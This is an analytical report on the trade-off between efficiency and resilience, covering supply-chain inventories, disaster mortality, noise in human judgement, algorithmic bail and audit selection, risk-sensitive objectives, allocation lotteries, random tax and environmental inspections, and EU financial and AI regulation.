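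When demand collapsed early in the pandemic, in early 2020, the share prices of American firms with larger inventories fell further. From May 2020, as supplies ran short, inventory improved firms' performance, which it had not done in other recent crises. In France, the pandemic hurt small companies with lean inventories more than large ones, presumably because large companies had more cash or more influence over suppliers.

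Toyota, which pioneered just-in-time production, kept its lean system after the 2011 earthquake in Japan but asked suppliers to stockpile several months' worth of computer chips, which were hard to replace. The stockpile helped Toyota keep its factories open during the chip shortage of early 2021, when competitors were closing theirs. But the shortage outlasted the stockpile, and Toyota cut its planned production for September 2021 by about 40%.

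This evidence supports a trade-off for shortages but not for every shock. *Lean Operations and Firm Resilience* (2025), which contrasts the pandemic with a recession, notes that there is little evidence on whether running a lean firm reduces the risk of financial distress. In a recession, the money a firm saved by holding less stock may be more useful than the stock.

The same choice appears across whole markets. According to *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), the pursuit of efficiency in the food trade from 1990 to 2015 concentrated crops where they were cheapest to grow, as with soy in the Brazilian Cerrado. Buyers have since begun to pay a "resilience premium" by spreading purchases among more countries. They evidently think efficiency had made them more vulnerable and that the extra cost is worth paying.

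### Richer places lose fewer lives

The best counterargument comes from natural disasters. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, studied 16,412 floods, storms, droughts and other weather disasters from 1980 to 2016. They divided deaths by the number of people living near each disaster, and economic damage by the area's income. Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the death rate fell by a factor of about 6.5 and the damage rate by a factor of nearly 5. Both rates were lower in richer countries, and in the later period the death rate in poorer countries was still 4.4 times as high.

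These are large improvements during decades when firms and governments were also pursuing efficiency. But some of the fall may come from better records. If a database includes more minor disasters each year, the typical death rate falls even if nobody is safer. Formetta and Feyen also didn't know the exact area each disaster affected, so they drew circles around its centre. The trend was similar for radii from 50 to 400 kilometres.

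They did not measure how severe each hazard was, so poorer countries might have had worse storms. Teber, Sippel and colleagues (2026), in *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, checked this using 7,061 disasters and an index of education, health and income in each region. People in the least developed regions were about three times as likely to die in a flood as people in the most developed ones, and 8.2 times as likely to die in a storm, though the storm figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 23). The general pattern held when they compared floods and storms of similar intensity. It generally took a more intense hazard to cause a recorded disaster in a highly developed region.

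Heatwaves are an exception in both studies, with higher recorded death rates in richer places. Their older populations may be more vulnerable, and poorer countries probably fail to record many heat deaths. In most comparisons, Teber and colleagues found no clear difference in economic losses relative to income, so development may protect lives better than property.

Both studies compare rich places with poor ones, so they don't show that *efficiency* makes people safer. A rich country may be safer because it spends money on flood defences that stand unused in most years. The evidence shows that economic gains can pay for protection, but not that people will use them this way, or that wealth would help as much in a disaster that hit every country at once and left nobody to send aid.

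Better prediction can save lives more directly. A cyclone killed about 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed fewer than 5,000 there in 2007. Bangladesh was still poor, but it had set up a warning system and built shelters. Better AI weather forecasts could save more lives, as long as the warnings reach people who can act on them.

### What inconsistent judgement costs

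If organisations kept human judgement for the sake of variety, they would also keep its inconsistency. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They asked underwriters at one insurance company to set prices for identical customers. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55% of their average, for example $9,500 and $16,700. The company's executives had expected about 10%.

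The errors don't cancel out just because some prices are too high and others too low. The company loses customers when it charges too much and loses money when it charges too little. For squared error,

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose underwriters charge $500 too little on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of $3,000. Removing the bias would reduce the average squared error by about 3%, and removing the noise would reduce it by 97%.

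Inconsistency can be much worse for the person whose case is being decided. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. About half the variance came from some judges being harsher overall, and the rest from judges disagreeing about which offenders deserved longer sentences.

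The best-known estimate of what a model could save comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They estimated that releasing defendants according to a model's predictions could have cut crime, including missed court appearances, by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without more crime. A separate model that predicted the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, because it applied their standards more consistently.

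These were simulations. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to infer it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released, much as the hiring study inferred how applicants without interviews would have fared. New York has also changed its bail laws since then, so the size of the possible benefit today is uncertain.

Later research has made the comparison less one-sided. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used weaker assumptions and found that at least 20% of the New York judges made systematic errors in predicting defendants' behaviour, which leaves open the possibility that many did not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. About 90% of judges did worse than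 the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. Replacing every judge with the algorithm would improve the average decision but lose the judgement of the few who know something the algorithm doesn't take into account.

### Inconsistency and variety of method

Most noise of this kind doesn't protect society from shocks. Suppose the toy bank from the beginning of this report employs 100 loan officers who use the same method but are stricter on some days than others. Two identical applicants may get different answers, which is unfair to the one who is refused. But the officers' random differences mostly average out over many loans, and none of the officers has allowed for a recession, so their inconsistency doesn't reduce the bank's losses in one.

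Now suppose a second bank uses a different method and lends mainly to repair shops, which gain customers when people can't afford to buy new things. Even if its officers were perfectly consistent, this bank could still lend after the recession. A society can therefore remove much of the inconsistency within organisations while keeping the variety of methods between them.

Random choices can sometimes protect a group. When animals chose at random between the valley and the plateau, some ended up where the flood couldn't reach them. Inconsistent sentencing offers no similar protection, because no shock would make it useful for one burglar to have served two years and another six.

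The benefit of varied judgements also depends on whether anyone can combine them or choose between them. An ensemble can average several models' scores, and a rejected borrower can try another lender. But a defendant usually gets one judge, so differences among the other judges don't help the defendant.

### When the trade-off holds

We can see when efficiency reduces resilience by imagining ten hospitals like the one described earlier, each with 850 patients on a normal day. Suppose that they can transfer patients to one another, and that a bed kept in storage, with staff on call, costs a tenth as much as an ordinary bed. The number of patients left without a bed is then:

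| Beds at each hospital | One hospital has 10% more patients | All ten have 10% more | All ten have 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 867 | 0 | 680 | 1,530 |
| 867, plus 68 in storage | 0 | 0 | 850 |

When an epidemic hits only one hospital, the lean system can absorb its 68 extra patients because the other nine hospitals have 153 free beds between them. Cutting beds becomes dangerous when a shock leaves every hospital needing help at once.

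Even then, closing 1,330 beds and storing 680 uses only about 5% of the savings and protects everyone if demand rises by 10%. The trade-off is severe if the hospitals spend all the savings on something else. But the stored beds, like the forester's firebreaks, suit the shock the planners expected. If demand rises by 20% instead, the system with 1,000 ordinary beds at each hospital does much better.

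The hospitals could instead save the money and spend it on whatever the next shock requires. This works if others still have the supplies to sell. In the spring of 2020, hospitals around the world were trying to buy the same masks and ventilators, and many couldn't get enough at any price.

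## Would a better objective or deliberate variety remove the problem?

Loi and van der Plas blame short-sighted incentives for much of the harm they describe. If they are right, organisations may need a better objective rather than less optimisation. An organisation that counted all the consequences of its decisions over many years would already have reason to try unfamiliar options, keep reserves and avoid irreversible choices.

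### The value of information and of waiting

The toy bank refuses applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, because it expects to lose $100 on each loan. But suppose the applicants belong to a new group, such as people who deliver food through an app, and the 60% is an average because the bank thinks the group is equally likely to repay 80% or 40% of its loans. If the bank lends to 100 of them this year, it expects to lose $10,000, but it will learn which figure is right. If it is 80%, the bank can lend to 1,000 of them next year and earn $100,000, and if it is 40%, the bank can stop lending to them.

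The test therefore adds $50,000 to next year's expected profit, for a net gain of $40,000. Economists call the $50,000 the value of information. A bank that judges each year's loans separately ignores this value and never runs the test. But even a bank that plans ahead should skip a test of this size if it expects fewer than 200 such applicants next year, because the information would then be worth less than the $10,000 the test costs.

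In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is irreversible, being able to decide later has value, even for someone who cares only about the average result. Their example was the development of wild land. A government that preserves a forest can still build on it later, when it knows more, but it can't get the forest back after building.

Suppose a bank can save 10 a year by replacing its experienced loan officers with a model, but can never rebuild the team. There is a 25% chance that conditions will change next year, in which case relying on the model would cost the bank 50 more than keeping the officers. Before next year's lending begins, the bank will find out whether conditions have changed.

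| Choice | This year | Next year, no change (75%) | Next year, change (25%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the officers now | 10 | 10 | −50 | 5 |
| Keep them for both years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep them this year, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |

A bank that considers only the first two choices will replace the officers now. Waiting is better than either because the bank can act on what it learns. If it could rehire the officers at no cost, it should replace them immediately, which gives an expected total of 17.5. It should also replace them now if the chance of a change is below 20%, so the value of waiting doesn't always justify caution.

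Both calculations use ordinary expected values and differ from the short-sighted version only in counting later decisions. The objection is therefore right in principle that minimising expected loss can leave room for exploration or caution. In practice, somebody at the bank has to think of the change in conditions and estimate its probability, and past loan files may contain no sign of it.

### Giving the worst cases more weight

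An organisation can also aim for something other than a low average loss. In *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, Holland and Tanabe (2023) treat machine learning as a choice between distributions of losses, and the average is only one way to compare them. They list resilience to rare catastrophes among the properties that a good average doesn't guarantee.

One alternative, which banks and investors already use, is conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. If L is the loss and α is 0.99,

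CVaR(L) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The best t is the level of loss at which the worst 1% begins. In the earlier river example, model A's squared error was 1 on ordinary days and 400 on one day in a thousand, while model B's was always 1.69. A had the lower average, but one in ten of its worst 1% of days has the error of 400. Its CVaR is therefore 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 1 = 40.9, compared with 1.69 for B, so a town that minimised CVaR would choose B.

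This works only if the town has recorded a disaster. If its 1,000 days of data include none, A's CVaR appears to be 1, and the town still chooses A. Even when the data include disasters, the estimate depends on only the worst ten days, so it is less reliable than an average of all 1,000.

Distributionally robust optimisation can help a town with no disaster on record. The town specifies a range of plausible probabilities and chooses the model f with the lowest expected loss under the least favourable of them:

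minimise over f: the maximum over Q of E_Q[loss(f)]

Q is any probability distribution in the range. After 1,000 days without a disaster, the town can't rule out a daily chance of 0.3%, because a clean record would still occur about 5% of the time. With a 0.3% chance, A's expected loss would be about 2.2, worse than B's 1.69, so the town would choose B. But it still needs to know how large the error could be, and if nobody has imagined an error of 20, it has no reason to prefer B.

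Minimax goes further by ignoring probabilities and minimising the largest possible loss. The toy bank can lose $700 by lending but at most $300 in missed profit by refusing, so it would refuse everyone, even applicants who are 99% likely to repay. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes a milder version that minimises regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the conditions that actually occur.

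Suppose again that the bank earns $200 a loan in a good year and loses $300 a loan in a recession. If it lends to 400 of 1,000 applicants, it misses $120,000 of profit in a good year and loses $120,000 in a recession. No other number of loans gives a smaller maximum regret. But if recessions occur in two years out of ten, lending to 400 applicants instead of all 1,000 reduces the bank's average annual profit from $100,000 to $40,000.

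Caution isn't always so expensive. In Newman and colleagues' model forest, penalising large fires barely reduced the average yield.

Some of the methods Holland and Tanabe survey could make decisions about rare events worse. When a few extreme values distort an estimate, statisticians often use a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. One version would count the error of 20 as 39 instead of 400, which would make A look even better than it does under squared error. Engineers call this robustness too, so an organisation that asks for a robust model should say what the model needs to be robust against.

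### What one organisation's objective leaves out

A bank that gives more weight to its own worst years can still endanger the banking system. In the earlier example of two banks and two assets, a bank that holds only asset A loses an average of 60 in its worst 5% of years, while a bank that splits its money equally between the assets loses 40. A bank that minimises this average loss, its CVaR, will therefore split its money, and if both banks do, they are more likely to fail together.

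Competition can also discourage exploration. Suppose ten banks will share the 1,000 delivery workers equally next year, and all of them can see the results of any test. A bank that runs the test pays $10,000 but gains only $5,000 from the information, because it will make only a tenth of the loans. No bank has reason to run the test, although the ten together would gain $40,000 after paying for it.

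An objective also can't include an event that nobody has thought of. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A town can use a range of probabilities for a flood of unknown frequency, but it won't include a dam failure in its calculations if nobody has noticed that the dam is cracking.

A government that minimised the whole country's loss would account for joint failures and shared information. But it doesn't make the banks' decisions, so it would have to change their incentives or restrict their choices, for example by paying for variety or requiring it. Each form of variety has a different drawback.

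### Lotteries among similar candidates

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose lotteries for scarce goods such as job interviews and medical treatment, mainly on grounds of fairness. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 49% chance, they think it unfair to give the second patient no chance at the kidney. They accept that a lottery between patients with 99% and 1% chances of survival could also be unfair, so they suggest holding lotteries only among people near the cut-off.

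With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, for example, the top 125 would get a place. The next 250 would enter a lottery for the other 125, with better odds for higher scores. If three organisations did this and each ran its own lottery, someone near the cut-off with a 50% chance at each would have a one-in-eight chance of being rejected by all three. With a shared ranking and no lottery, the same person might be certain to be rejected by all three.

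Jain and colleagues tested the idea on Swiss unemployment data from 2003. They imagined a programme with places for a quarter of people, meant to help those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of the choices were correct on average. Allocating half of the places by lottery lowered this figure by only 0.8%. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, giving up about 2% of expected benefit led to a fall of more than 20% in the share of people whom everyone rejected.

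The loss can be even smaller if the lottery focuses on people whose predictions are unstable. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different random halves of the training data. People selected by all the models got a place, and those selected by only some entered a lottery. With one type of model, this assigned 32% of places by lottery but lowered the share of correct choices only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

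These lotteries wouldn't have helped the imagined Steve Jobs, because his score was far below the cut-off. Jain and colleagues also tested a lottery for outliers, the people least like anyone in the training data. They pooled the few places that outliers would have won on their scores and gave every outlier an equal chance of getting one. About 2% of the places went to this lottery, and 20% of people were eligible. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, that would mean five places for 200 people, or a 2.5% chance each, so an exceptional outsider would usually still lose unless many organisations held such lotteries. The share of correct choices fell by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

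The organisation makes slightly worse choices, and people just above the cut-off lose a guaranteed place. The benefit is also likely to be smaller in hiring, because each person takes only one job and employers already move down their lists when their first choices take jobs elsewhere.

Jain and colleagues oppose lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant has a right to a separate judgement. They also don't think human inconsistency can replace a lottery, because people's biases often concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

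### Tax audits and inspections chosen by prediction

Regulators can inspect only a small part of what they regulate, so they have had to decide how much of their inspection to use for exploration. Suppose half of a country's taxpayers are builders and half are dentists, and the tax agency's model predicts that builders under-report their income more often. The agency uses all 1,000 of its audits on builders. If the share of dentists who under-report rises from 5% to 30%, the agency won't find out, and retraining the model won't help because there are no recent audits of dentists to train it on. But if the agency chose 100 of its audits at random, about 50 would be of dentists, and it would find about 15 who under-report, compared with two or three before the rise.

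Most audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, target returns that look suspicious, while a smaller research programme audits a random sample to estimate how much tax people fail to report. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the research audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one system could do both jobs. Each year the system chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. It chose at random for the first two years, and it received results a year late, as often happens in practice.

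| How the system chose audits | Unreported tax found | Bias in estimate of average under-reporting | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
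| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing 10% of audits at random lowered the revenue by about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and cut the bias by more than half. The adaptive method removed nearly all the bias. It groups returns by predicted risk and gives every group some chance of an audit, with a higher chance for riskier groups. To estimate the total, it weights each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a return with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten returns.

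This weighting also makes the adaptive estimate vary widely, because one surprising audit in a rarely sampled group can change the estimate for the whole country. The typical error, which combines bias and standard deviation, is about 31% for the adaptive method, 19% for auditing the highest predicted amounts and 10% for the version with 10% random audits. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the adaptive method because public agencies often need unbiased estimates. For an agency that can accept some bias, the simpler version with 10% random audits may be better.

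The system that never deliberately explored found the most tax, which counts against the idea that exploitation soon gets stuck. Henderson and colleagues suggest that yearly changes in the returns and errors in the model made it explore by accident, but warn that this might not be enough in a larger population. The system also began with two years of random audits, so the test doesn't show what would happen to an agency that had never conducted any.

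The IRS has since cut its random audits. The research programme audited about 45,000 returns for the 2001 tax year, 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress. An AI model now helps choose the returns. For 2021, every return had a chance of being among the first 1,500, but the model weighted the selection towards returns that might reveal new kinds of under-reporting. The other 2,500 were returns predicted to have a lot of unpaid tax.

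The smaller sample makes it harder to learn about particular groups. It used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers, but now includes fewer than 500. If both samples were simple random samples, the margin of error for this group would have more than doubled. IRS officials told GAO that the cut would also make the overall estimate less certain, and that they were looking for ways to add data from targeted audits. Those data could bring back the bias that random audits avoid.

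Staff cuts are likely to reduce the evidence further. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials are concerned the IRS will conduct too few audits to train new models reliably, or to retrain old ones after a change in tax law. By May 2025, other priorities had led the IRS to pause work on a process for validating the models that choose research audits, according to an update to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The agency also has a financial reason to use its remaining auditors on the most suspicious returns, since audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, as CBS News reported in *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

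Environmental inspectors face a similar choice. American regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and inspect fewer than 10% in a year. Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018) describes a study by Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks, who estimated that targeting by predicted risk could find up to seven times as many violations. Their estimate fell to twice as many under more realistic constraints, including a minimum chance of inspection for every facility. Most of that drop may come from other constraints, such as each state's inspection budget, so we can't attribute it all to random inspections.

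Hino and colleagues warn that a facility may relax its standards if it knows its predicted risk is low, and suggest some random inspections to prevent this. But a small number of random inspections may deter few violators. If regulators made 30,000 inspections a year and chose a tenth of them at random, a facility with a low score would have about a 1% chance of a visit. A plant that saves $20,000 by polluting would then lose money on average only if it expected a fine of more than $2 million when caught. Random inspections might still reveal that such plants had begun to pollute.

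A model can perform well despite patchy data. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* describes a model for hazardous-waste inspections whose data covered only about 2% of sites. Its developers expected it to raise the share of inspections that found severe violations by 46%. In a national field test against the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) inspection targets, it raised the share by 79%. The University of Chicago's E&E Lab gives the figure as 82%. The lab says the EPA has since adopted the model nationwide, and it is developing similar models for air and water pollution.

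This is strong evidence that selective data doesn't always ruin a model. But the test compared the model's targets with the agency's, so it couldn't measure violations at sites that neither would have chosen. Such sites exist even among large producers of hazardous waste. E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that inspectors visited 5,499 of the 6,827 large producers between 2020 and 2024, leaving about a fifth uninspected.

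Random inspections can also show whether inspections work. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an American workplace-safety programme that had allocated some inspections at random, which let them compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not inspected. Each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over the next five years. They also estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. The random inspections were less effective than well-targeted ones, but they provided the evidence needed to improve the targeting.

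A regulator with an exploration budget gives up some revenue or misses some violations, and honest taxpayers and firms lose time to inspections. In Henderson and colleagues' test, more than half of purely random audits found almost nothing. The public benefits from the information, so it could reasonably fund these audits separately and even compensate honest people for their time.

### Different models, supplier limits and manual fallbacks

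Exploration within one organisation doesn't prevent a shared failure if every organisation uses the same model. A regulator could require banks to use different ones, but some would then have to accept a worse model. In the earlier example with nine banks, no longer using the majority's answer could triple a bank's risk of missing a recession. The regulator could compensate banks for this with lower capital requirements, but that would remove some of the protection it was trying to add.

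The regulator would also need to check that the models differed. It could run every bank's model on the same imaginary recessions and see which banks would keep lending. This would reveal some shared errors, but only for recessions the regulator had imagined.

A requirement for variety needn't cover every decision. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue for concentrating on severe bottlenecks, which are points that restrict many people's opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if failing it rules someone out completely. By this standard, a screening tool that most large employers use matters more than one that only a few shops use. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite a 2023 figure that more than 60% of America's 100 largest companies used HireVue, about twice the share that HireVue reported in 2021.

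Limiting each supplier's market share would reduce the number of organisations that one faulty update could affect. Suppose 80 of 100 firms use a supplier whose model is wrong 4% of the time, and the other 20 use rivals whose models are wrong 6% of the time. If a regulator limits every supplier to 40 firms, a fault can reach at most 40 firms instead of 80, but the average error rate rises from 4.4% to 5.2%. Customers of the 40 firms that had to switch would face more mistakes. The limit would achieve little if the suppliers had all built their products on the same foundation model.

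Of these measures, only manual fallbacks could keep an organisation working when every model is unusable. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person examine any case with a rare combination of features. They point out that a model's confidence may be high in such a case because the model has no similar examples, so reviewing only low-confidence cases isn't enough.

Sending some cases to people every day also keeps their skills in use. If a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and has staff review 2% of them at $50 each, the reviews cost $100,000 a year, which the lender would probably pass on to its customers. Those staff would review only eight cases per working day, but would have to handle 400 if the model failed. They could deal with the most urgent cases, but the lender would need to train many more people to keep up with the rest. Competitors that skipped the reviews would have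 lower costs until something went wrong, so a regulator might have to require every lender to keep a fallback.

### What current rules require

EU rules already require some of these protections, but they don't require different organisations to use different models. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to assess whether they depend too heavily on one technology provider. They must also plan how to leave providers that support critical functions, and test how they would continue after a disruption. The law doesn't limit a provider's market share. Many banks could therefore use the same supplier and all plan to move to the same alternative if it failed, even if each bank's plan was sound on its own.

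The EU's 2024 AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions backup plans as one way to make them robust. If these systems keep learning in use, their developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later training data. This last rule addresses part of the problem with predictive inspections, but it doesn't require anyone to set aside a budget for random cases.

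An older banking law comes closest to protecting variety. The Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires supervisors to compare the results of banks' internal models on the same portfolios and to investigate banks whose results differ greatly from the rest. Under the directive, any correction must not lead to standardised or preferred methods, or cause herd behaviour. Banks remain free, however, to choose similar models on their own.
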